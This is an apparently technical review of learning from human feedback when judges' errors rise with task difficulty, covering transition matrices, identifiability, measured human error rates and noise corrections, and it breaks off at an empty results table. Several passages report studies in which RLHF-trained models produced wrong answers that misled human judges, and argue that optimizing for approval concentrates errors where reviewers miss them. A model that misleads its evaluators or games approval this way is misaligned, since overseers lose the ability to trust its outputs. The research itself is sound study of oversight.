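# Learning from human feedback whose errors increase with task difficulty

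## Human feedback as noisy labels

Methods for learning from human feedback train AI systems on people's judgements of model outputs. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe as three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. If people make a predictable mistake in the first step, the reward model learns to predict it, and the last step rewards the original model for outputs that people would mistakenly rate highly.

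In the simplest case, a person reads a question and an AI system's answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. The mark will almost always be correct on school arithmetic, but the same person, working just as hard, will make more mistakes on a long proof or a thousand lines of unfamiliar code. Statisticians call such marks noisy labels, and theoretical work on learning from them goes back at least to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird. Several methods are now proven to work under certain conditions. Most of these conditions restrict how errors may vary from one example to the next, so an error rate that rises with difficulty is hard for nearly all of the methods to handle.

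### Clean labels, noisy labels and the transition matrix

An example x consists of a question and the AI's answer. The clean label Y is whether the answer is actually right, and the noisy label Ỹ is whether a human judge marked it right. η(x) is the probability that the answer is right given x, and η̃(x) is the probability that a judge approves it. A learner needs η(x), but the recorded labels let it estimate η̃(x).

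The transition matrix T(x) connects the two. Its rows are the true classes and its columns are the recorded ones:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 − e₊(x) | e₊(x) |
| Answer is wrong | e₋(x) | 1 − e₋(x) |

Here e₊(x) is the rate at which judges reject a right answer and e₋(x) the rate at which they approve a wrong one. An approval can come about in two ways, from a right answer that the judge read correctly or from a wrong answer that slipped through. Adding the two gives

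η̃(x) = (1 − e₊(x)) η(x) + e₋(x) (1 − η(x)) = (1 − e₊(x) − e₋(x)) η(x) + e₋(x).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this relation for arbitrary error rates, and most two-class results in the field start from it. With K classes, the matrix is K × K, and its entry T_ij(x) is the probability that judges record class j when the true class is i.

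Noise models differ in how freely T(x) may vary. Under symmetric noise, which Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write out for K classes, every label is wrong with the same probability δ, and the errors spread evenly over the other classes at δ/(K − 1) each. Class-dependent noise allows a different rate for each true class, but one matrix T still serves all examples. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at much the same rate whatever the background or the angle of the photograph. Their example of instance-dependent noise is a blurry X-ray, which is likelier to get a wrong diagnosis than a sharp one of the same disease. (The vocabulary is not settled. Menon and colleagues keep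 "instance-dependent" for the case where both classes have the same flip rate at each example; here it means any noise whose rates depend on the example.)

Modelling instance-dependent noise is a much larger problem than modelling class-dependent noise. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) notes that, with K classes, K² unknown constants become K² unknown functions of an input that may have thousands of dimensions. Yet real label noise does seem to be instance-dependent. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used dataset with naturally occurring label errors, which rejected the hypothesis that the noise is independent of the example.

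Difficulty-dependent noise is instance-dependent noise whose error rate rises with the difficulty or novelty of the task, written d. Islam and colleagues produced similar noise artificially by degrading images by known amounts and having a pool of classifiers label them. The errors increased with the severity of the damage and tended toward particular wrong labels. For example, speckle thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until its open top closes into a loop and the digit looks like a 9.

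### Why one label per example does not suffice

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) applies this definition to a single example x, where the unknowns are the noise transition matrix T(x) and the clean class probabilities. These are identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of observations, except when the values differ only by a renaming of the classes.

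With one label per example, the judges' error rates and the probability that an answer is right are not identifiable, as Liu and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose judges approve answers like x 70% of the time. The answer could be certainly right, with judges flipping 30% of all labels, which gives 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Or it could have a 70% chance of being right, with judges rejecting right answers at a rate of 0.1 and approving wrong ones at a rate of 0.233, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7.

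If the answer is certainly wrong, and judges approve 70% of wrong answers of this kind while rejecting only 5% of right ones, the observed approval rate is still 0.7. An approval rate of 0.7 is therefore compatible with an answer that is certainly right, probably right or certainly wrong.

More data of the same kind does not help. A million examples resembling x, each with one mark, would fix the approval rate to three decimal places, but would still leave one equation with three unknowns, η(x), e₊(x) and e₋(x). Under class-dependent noise, all examples share the same two error rates, so each new example adds one equation and only one unknown. The unknowns still outnumber the equations, but a single outside fact about the error rates helps with every example. Under instance-dependent noise, each example may add three unknowns. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng,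 Zhi and colleagues, 2026) calls identifying such noise "generally ill-posed" without strong assumptions, and *MIND* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating T(x), treats non-identifiability as the central obstacle.

A single noisy label per example has to be supplemented with other information. This can be an anchor point, which is an example whose true class is known for certain, or further judgements of the same example. Liu and colleagues prove that three judgements suffice if they are independent and informative. The central question is whether such additions still work when errors increase with difficulty.

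### Two running examples

Two invented cases illustrate the arithmetic. In both, task difficulty d is uniformly distributed from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The linear increase in error rate is a simplifying assumption, and real judges may behave differently.

In the symmetric example, the flip rate is 0.05 + 0.6d. The example is called symmetric because this rate is the same for right and wrong answers, but in textbook symmetric noise the rate would not change with d. Judges err on 5% of the easiest tasks and 65% of the hardest, and the average flip rate is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35. The rate passes one half at d = 0.75, so the recorded label is wrong more often than right on the hardest quarter of tasks.

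In the approval example, judges approve wrong answers at a rate of 0.05 + 0.6d but reject right answers at a constant rate of 0.05. One would expect this pattern if hard tasks mainly make flaws difficult to spot, because a judge who misses the flaw in a wrong answer approves it, but a right answer has no flaw to miss.

| d | Symmetric example: flip rate | Symmetric example: e₊ + e₋ | Approval example: wrong answers approved | Approval example: e₊ + e₋ |
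|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose that half of the answers are right at every difficulty d. In the symmetric example, judges then approve half of all answers at every d because the errors in the two directions cancel, so the overall approval rate does not reveal the errors. In the approval example, the approval rate is 0.5 + 0.3d, which rises from 50% on the easiest tasks to 80% on the hardest, although the answers are no better. Over the same range, the share of approved answers that are wrong grows from 5% to about 41%.

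The ambiguity from the previous section reappears here. A right answer to a task of medium difficulty gets a 65% approval rate in the symmetric example, and so does a wrong answer to a task of the greatest difficulty in the approval example.

### Losing rank and losing diagonal dominance

As d rises, T(x) can deteriorate in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both happen at d = 0.75 in the symmetric example.

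With two classes, T(x) loses full rank when its rows are identical, or equivalently when e₊(x) + e₋(x) = 1. The term containing η(x) then vanishes from the formula for η̃(x). Judges approve right and wrong answers equally often, so their marks on such examples contain no information about the truth. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) builds this condition into its noise model, in which labels are always correct on unconfusing examples and independent of the true class on confusing ones.

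T(x) loses diagonal dominance when the correct label is no longer the most likely one to be recorded for some true class. In the approval example this happens beyond d = 0.75, where most judges approve a wrong answer. But the two error rates never sum to more than 0.70, so T(x) stays invertible up to d = 1. On the hardest tasks, judges approve 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. A rejection is therefore seven times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it is still strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

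Using this information requires knowing the error rates. Zhu and colleagues use the two-class formula to derive a shifted cut-off: an answer is more likely right than wrong when its approval rate is at least 1/2 + (e₋(x) − e₊(x))/2. In the approval example at d = 1, the cut-off is 0.80, which lies between the approval rates of right answers (0.95) and wrong answers (0.65). Without the error rates, a learner that takes the majority mark as the truth will accept every hard answer, including the wrong ones.

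In the symmetric example, the error rates sum to more than 1 once d exceeds 0.75. The matrix is invertible again and the labels are informative, but they are wrong more often than right. Anyone who knew this could reverse every mark and do better than the judges, but no one could learn it from the marks alone. Liu and colleagues define identifiability only up to a renaming of the classes, and renaming the classes turns a judge who is right 65% of the time into one who is wrong 65% of the time. Diagonal dominance is one assumption that would distinguish the two, but it does not hold when d exceeds 0.75.

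Menon and colleagues assume that e₊(x) + e₋(x) is below 1 at every example, and Zhu and colleagues stress that agreement on average is not enough. In the symmetric example, the two error rates average 0.35 each and sum to 0.70, but Menon and colleagues' condition still fails on a quarter of the tasks. The approval example satisfies that condition everywhere but violates the assumption of Feng and colleagues, who require diagonal dominance at every x.

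With two classes, diagonal dominance implies full rank, since two rates below one half cannot sum to 1. With three classes even this breaks down. Suppose judges record classes A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.21 and 0.39 when the truth is A, with probabilities 0.21, 0.40 and 0.39 when it is B, and with probabilities 0.305, 0.305 and 0.39 when it is C. The correct label is the likeliest in every row. Yet the last row is the average of the other two, so no quantity of labels can tell an example of class C from an even mixture of A and B. (In linear algebra "diagonally dominant" usually means something stronger, which would rule this out.)

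### Difficulty, novelty and ambiguity

The variable d covers several properties of a task that affect different parts of the problem. A task may be difficult for the judge, unlike anything in the training data, or ambiguous in itself.

The error rates in T(x) rise with the item's difficulty for the judge. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and divide its errors into those tied to the item, those tied to an annotator's stable habits, and passing lapses. In their example of an item-level error, two annotators both label the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression "unverifiable", when the correct label is "false". An annotator without medical knowledge who keeps mislabelling a claim about vitamin D makes the second kind of error, and a better-informed colleague would disagree. A tired annotator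 who labels a fact about Venus correctly once and incorrectly the next time makes the third kind. Disagreement exposes lapses and differences of expertise, but it does not expose systematic errors, which are mistakes that everyone makes.

Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for machines. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models, and compared it with human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the accuracy of 35 models on mathematics questions. The simulations in *Design-Based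 Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) use separate variables for difficulty shared by people and machines, difficulty only for people, and difficulty only for machines. For flip rates, the relevant difficulty is the one people face, and a model's failure rate is at best a rough proxy for it.

Novelty relative to the training data makes learning harder even if every label is correct, because the learner has few similar examples. Novel tasks are often also difficult to judge, since judges have had little practice with them, so d covers both novelty and difficulty. But the two can occur separately. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a classifier of facial expressions with two uncertainty scores, one for ambiguity and one for unfamiliarity. Faces that annotators disagreed about scored high on ambiguity, and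 images unlike the training data scored high on unfamiliarity. The scores separated the two imperfectly on ordinary photographs, where human disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the ambiguity score and 0.59 with the unfamiliarity score.

Real ambiguity belongs to η(x), not T(x). If a question has two reasonable readings, the clean label itself is uncertain, and judges can disagree without any of them making an error. This is common in comparisons of AI responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of responses, and traced over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts. Counting all of those disagreements as label noise would badly overstate how often people are mistaken.

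Ambiguity nevertheless makes noise more harmful. If the clean label is certain and T(x) is diagonally dominant, the majority mark is correct. Feng and colleagues show that this is no longer guaranteed when the clean label is uncertain. In the approval example at d = 0.5, judges wrongly approve only 35% of bad answers. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.59, so well before either threshold, most judges approve an answer that is probably wrong.

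### Why d should rise as AI improves

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that people who oversee AI must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with each model generation. Casper and colleagues class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, one that better practice within the method can reduce but not remove. They expect the problem to be worst when a system is more capable than the people judging it, whose errors are then very hard to model.

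Errors in human feedback do not increase with difficulty on every task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable, from fuzzy tasks, where it is hard to say what a good output is. A proof that a computer can check is easy to judge however hard it was to find. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. They argue that such decisions become harder for people to evaluate as AI agents design more elaborate experiments.

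Training may add to the effect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers optimize a model for human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This argument from incentives doesn't estimate the size of the effect, but it suggests that optimization raises e₋(x), the rate at which judges approve wrong answers. It gives no comparable reason for judges to reject more right answers. The approval example is therefore the more worrying of the two models, even though its matrix never loses rank.

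## How human error changes with task difficulty

Both running examples assume that people make more errors as tasks get harder, and that on the hardest tasks most judges approve a wrong answer. They leave open whether judges make errors on the same answers, which determines how much repeated judgement can help. Researchers can test all of this on tasks with known answers. Ideally, they would grade tasks by difficulty, have several people judge each answer, and count errors on right and wrong answers separately. None of the experiments below does all three, so each shows only part of how error changes with difficulty.

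### Does error rise with difficulty?

The simplest evidence comes from photographs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labelled each image, and each of the three resulting sets of labels was wrong on 17 to 18% of images when compared with the official labels. For CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 finer classes, each image was labelled by one worker, and 40% of the labels were wrong. Even when choosing among 20 broad groups, workers were wrong 26% of the time. The new labels for the two collections are together known as CIFAR-N.

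Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended on the image as well as its class. They sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar images and estimated a row of the transition matrix for each cluster. They then generated artificial noise with the same average matrix but no dependence on the image. The human rows differed from the artificial ones far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), so a single matrix T cannot fully describe the errors, even on thumbnails of cats and trucks. The clusters are not ordered by difficulty, however, so this is evidence that error rates vary between images but not that they rise with difficulty. The jump from 18% to 40% suggests that they do rise, but having 100 options also gives workers more chances to choose a wrong label.

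Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, graded tasks by difficulty. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions about nearby cities, science questions from elementary to graduate level, and practical chores such as reformatting a schedule. They used a first survey to build a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail. In a second survey, participants, most of them not experts, marked AI models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, made more errors on harder questions, but participants did not reject more answers. Participants missed few enough errors for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is straightforward.

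The flat rejection rate suggests that e₋(x), the rate at which judges approve wrong answers, rises with difficulty, as in the approval example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges approve 80% of answers at every difficulty and reject 5% of right ones. If 80% of the answers to easy questions are right, judges must approve 20% of the wrong ones, since 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. If only half of the answers to hard questions are right, they must approve 65% of the wrong ones, since 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.80. The approval rate could also stay flat if judges rejected fewer right answers as questions got harder, but that is hard to believe.

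The study does not give the actual curve. It measures wrong answers that people believed as a share of all non-evasive answers, and this share also grows when models err more often. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* gives 10 to 40% as the typical share of wrong answers that participants took to be right, which would keep e₋(x) below one half.

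Errors on right answers may rise too, depending on how the judge checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems mainly made AI judges reject more right answers. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare, so on hard problems they often rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. A person who checks by re-solving would presumably do the same, while a person who looks for flaws would be more likely to miss them and approve a wrong answer. The approval example describes only judges who look for flaws.

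### How much of the error belongs to the item

The framework of Chew and colleagues can also put a number on each of its three sources of error. It gives every judgement a score,

score = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j stands for the true label of item j, β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for the stable habits of annotator i, and σ_ijt for whatever affects that annotator on occasion t. A logistic curve then turns the score into the probability of a correct label. Because the terms add up before the conversion, a hard item and a careless annotator multiply each other's effect on the odds of an error.

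Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 3,814 judgements of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and did the task again two months later. The estimated variances were 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for occasions. A typical annotator had an 18% probability of error on a typical item (odds of 0.22). This rises to about 32% if the item is one standard deviation harder, 23% if the annotator is one standard deviation less reliable, and 22% if the occasion is one standard deviation less favourable. Replacing a poor annotator with a good one therefore reduces errors much less than replacing a hard item with an easy one, but hard items can rarely be replaced when they are the ones that matter.

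Ambiguity predicted errors, while sentence length and the number of shared words barely did. The odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items, which corresponds to a rise in the error rate from about 6% to 35%. This figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. As explained earlier, real ambiguity also belongs to η(x), not to the error rates.

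The more serious limitation is that the model defines an error as a departure from the consensus label. If all four annotators make the same mistake, it counts all four labels as correct. The model can therefore be used to show that error rises with difficulty, but not that the most common answer is wrong.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Wei and colleagues compared workers' labels with the official ones in CIFAR-100 and found that the label workers chose most often was wrong for at least three classes: pine tree, shrew and streetcar. The transition matrix is therefore not diagonally dominant, even for ordinary people labelling everyday photographs. Some of the other errors in CIFAR-100 are debatable. For example, the official label for a picture of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but many workers wrote "man". The ten-class version has no class whose most common label is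 wrong. Workers mix up its most confused pair, truck and automobile, about 25 to 30% of the time.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of human error in judging AI answers. People judged a model's answers from before and after the model was trained with a reward meant to stand in for human approval. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. The model for the reading task was trained in two versions, one with a reward model specialised in such questions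 and one with a reward model fitted to general human preferences.

| Task | Error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the questions are equally hard before and after training, and only the answers have changed. How hard an answer is to judge evidently depends on the answer as much as on the question, and training can make judging harder. Lack of effort does not explain the change either, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

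After training, judges in both versions of the reading task approved most wrong answers. The error rates also reveal something about right answers. The model answered about half of the reading questions correctly, and when half of the answers are right, the overall error rate is the average of e₊ and e₋. With the general reward, an average of 48.2% and an e₋ of 70.2% put e₊ at roughly 26%. The two rates then sum to about 0.96, very close to the value of 1 at which marks carry no information. With the specialised reward, an error rate of 58.5% would put the sum at about 1.17, which means that reversing every mark would have improved on the judges. (These are rough estimates, because the two columns cover different sets of questions.)

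These numbers may not apply fully to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward only how persuasive an argument sounded. The model being trained was given so little of each passage that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. When the researchers repaired the general-reward version and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgements.

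Their critique undermines the claim that standard training produces misleading answers on this scale, but not the measurements of the judges. However the arguments were produced, competent readers with three minutes each accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. The table is therefore good evidence that e₋ can exceed one half, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, revisited the question with models that had gone through ordinary training. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students judged 84% correctly from the answer alone and 81% when they also saw the model's written justification, so their error rates were far below 50%. For larger comparisons, the researchers used AI raters, which agreed moderately with the students.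 They measured how often raters who had accepted a wrong answer without a justification caught the error when shown the justification. For one small model on school arithmetic, raters caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. Across seven models, wrong answers from the more accurate models tended to be harder to catch.

This supports the direction of Wen and colleagues' result without the faulty set-up, though with smaller effects and mostly without human judges. It also means a better model can be wrong less often and still raise e₋(x), because its remaining errors are more convincing.

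### Shared errors

Three labels per image allow a rough test of whether the CIFAR-10 workers made the same errors. At least one label was wrong on 40.21% of images, so all three were right on 59.79%. All three agreed on 60.27%, so the workers were unanimous and wrong on about 0.5%. A majority vote cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%.

The errors were still not quite independent. If every image had been equally hard and the workers had erred independently, two or more labels would have been wrong on 8.3% of images. The majority label was wrong on 9.03%, which can happen only when at least two labels are wrong, so errors clustered mildly on some images. On easy material like this, repeated labelling gives most of the benefit it would give if errors were independent.

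People judging programs tended to make the same errors. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between two judges' ratings of the same program, but only 0.49 between a judge's rating and whether the program was correct. If the judges' errors were independent given a program's correctness, the correlation between two judges would be the product of their correlations with correctness, or 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, which is less than half the reported figure. The judges may have shared errors because they wrote 2.4 test cases per program on average and avoided large or complicated inputs, so a program that handled simple cases and failed on hard ones would fool most of them. A majority vote among such judges would more precisely estimate whether a program passes simple tests, rather than whether it is correct.

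Evaluators can share other shortcuts just as easily. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

Another source of shared error is the AI assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. In 399 answers to questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns in conversation with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who took none did best.

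Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error by the model, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence is only correlational, and harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. In a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read, the number of turns made no difference, as expected if nobody could answer from their own knowledge.

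They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could talk with it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

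In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on what to check. They were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. The model's answers were right 75% of the time.

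The model was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. On these, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their research, although less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Judges who always deferred to the model would all be wrong on the same 12 questions, so adding more of them would not help. Actual participants did not defer completely, but in the statistical model of their confidence in the right answer, the variance between questions was still almost nine times the variance between participants. Chew and colleagues found a ratio of about six on a quite different task.

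Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones. They also didn't vary difficulty, so the experiments don't show whether deference grows as questions get harder.

### Answer keys of easier and harder benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI models are another source of evidence on how human error changes with difficulty. Their answer keys are labels that human experts wrote with some care. If expert error rises with difficulty, harder benchmarks should have more errors in their answer keys.

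Human errors appear to become more common as tasks get harder. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions on many subjects. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites this estimate, is a checked and corrected edition of the exam, with a separate set of questions that remain in dispute.

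In contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of statistics exams, reports wrong answer keys only at the easiest level. It lists two among 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school exam, none among 40 at introductory college level and none among eight at doctoral level. Eight questions are far too few for a comparison, since even if 30% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, eight randomly chosen keys would all be correct about 6% of the time. The auditors also reviewed only questions where at most one AI model's answer matched the key, so they would have missed a wrong key that several models agreed with.

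The larger problem is how benchmark questions are selected. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models had failed, and many recent benchmarks use similar filters. A question with a wrong answer key passes such a filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the filter keeps every question the models appear to fail. If models can solve half of the other 950, the filter keeps 475 of them plus the 50, so about 10% of the benchmark has wrong keys. If models can solve 90%, it keeps only 95 plus the 50, and the share with wrong keys rises to 34%. A benchmark's error rate can therefore rise as models improve, without any change in how well people judge hard questions.

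Reviewing questions can reduce the share with wrong answer keys. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop that accepted a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Contributors had to write out full solutions, which in several cases exposed a mistake in the question. Many revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' responses. All questions then went through two rounds of checking, and those that every model had failed went back to their contributors for another review. A benchmark made this way could be very hard and still have few wrong keys. Published error rates therefore reflect difficulty, filtering and the amount of checking. To separate these effects, auditors would have to take random samples of questions before any filtering and check them with equal care at every level of difficulty.

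### The shape of the curve, and where measurement stops

None of these results fits a single error rate for all tasks. Human error seems to stay low on tasks that are easy to check, such as anagrams, even when they are hard to solve. On tasks that are hard to check, the best-supported pattern is that of the approval example, in which judges approve more wrong answers as difficulty increases. They can approve more than half of wrong answers when the answers are persuasive and time is short. The example's 5% rejection rate for right answers is too low, however, since readers in the 2024 experiment probably rejected about 26% of them. There is little evidence for the symmetric example, in which judges also come to reject most right answers, except the 58.5% error rate from a faulty training set-up.

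Both examples use a straight line for convenience. No one has measured human error at enough levels of difficulty, counting right and wrong answers separately, to tell whether it levels off at one half, where judges are only guessing, or rises above that, where they mislead the learner.

All of these measurements also depend on somebody knowing the answer by other means. It came from official labels for the photographs, readers without a time limit for the passages, prepared test suites for the programs, and specialists for the questions on law and surgery. The tasks were thus hard for the judges but manageable for someone else. Applying the results to experts at the limit of their ability means assuming that they will behave like laypeople at the limit of theirs, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it. For the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, there may be no one who can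 supply the answer. The same is true of most comparisons between two AI responses, where the judges' preference is usually the only record of which one is better.

Human error becomes hard to measure even before tasks are too difficult to have reference answers, because the answers also become less accurate as tasks get harder. If 30% of the answers in a key were wrong, a judge who never made a mistake would appear to have an error rate of 30%.

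## Anchor points and a single transition matrix

Measuring human error directly requires reference answers, which are scarce for hard tasks. But under class-dependent noise, a learner can estimate the judges' error rates from the noisy labels alone. The standard method uses anchor points, which are examples whose true class is certain. Once the error rates are known, several corrections make training on noisy labels equivalent, given enough data, to training on clean ones. All of these corrections assume that the same matrix of error rates, T, applies to every example. If it doesn't, the result depends on which examples the learner used to estimate T.

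### Reading a row of T from an anchor point

Judges approve a certainly wrong answer only by mistake, so its approval rate η̃(x) equals e₋, and likewise the rejection rate of a certainly right answer equals e₊. With K classes, judges record class j with probability Σₖ T_kj P(Y = k | x). At an anchor point for class i, only the k = i term remains, so the recorded labels follow the distribution in row i of T.

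Nobody has to point out the anchor points in advance. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed for two classes that e₋ can't exceed the approval rate of any example, provided that e₊ + e₋ is below 1. The lowest approval rate in the data is then an upper bound on e₋, and equals it if at least one answer is certainly wrong. The lowest rejection rate gives e₊ in the same way. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes:

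1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels, so that it predicts the probability of each recorded label for each example.
2. For each class i, find the example with the highest predicted probability of being recorded as i.
3. Use the predicted label probabilities of that example as row i of T.

The search in step 2 can include unlabelled examples. Patrini and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers T if every class has an anchor point and the classifier models the noisy labels accurately. They consider the second condition harder to justify. In most of their experiments they took the example at the 97th percentile instead of the highest, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a single overconfident prediction.

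If the chosen example is not an anchor point, step 3 yields a mixture of rows. Suppose both error rates are 0.05 and the answer that looks best has only a 90% chance of being right. Its approval rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.86, so the procedure estimates e₊ as 0.14 instead of 0.05. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example of how small errors of this kind can matter, in which a change to two entries of T, amounting to 2% of the matrix, moves the most probable class from the fourth to the third.

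### Correcting the learner

With both error rates known, solving the two-class formula for η(x) gives

η(x) = (η̃(x) − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

A learner could fit η̃(x) and convert it afterwards, but there are three well-known ways to build the correction into training.

Backward correction changes the loss, the number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Patrini and colleagues multiply the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. With two classes, an approved answer then contributes

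[(1 − e₋) × loss if right − e₊ × loss if wrong] / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

If both error rates are 0.05, the corrected loss for a "right" label is 1.056 times the loss for "right" minus 0.056 times the loss for "wrong". Averaged over the judges' errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. When T is close to singular, however, the divisor is close to zero, so a few labels can dominate training.

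Forward correction changes the predictions instead of the loss. The network predicts clean class probabilities, T converts them into probabilities of recorded labels, and the loss compares these with the labels that judges recorded. T does not need to be inverted. The guarantee is slightly weaker because only the best classifier, not the loss of every classifier, is the same as on clean data. Forward correction still usually did better in the experiments.

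Liu and Tao's reweighting method multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, which is the probability that the recorded label is the clean one divided by the probability that judges record that label. For an approved answer, the weight is η(x)/η̃(x). The weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex and therefore easy to minimize.

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on images whose labels they had corrupted themselves. At the highest noise level, affected classes turned into a similar class 60% of the time. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

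| Images | No correction | Forward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
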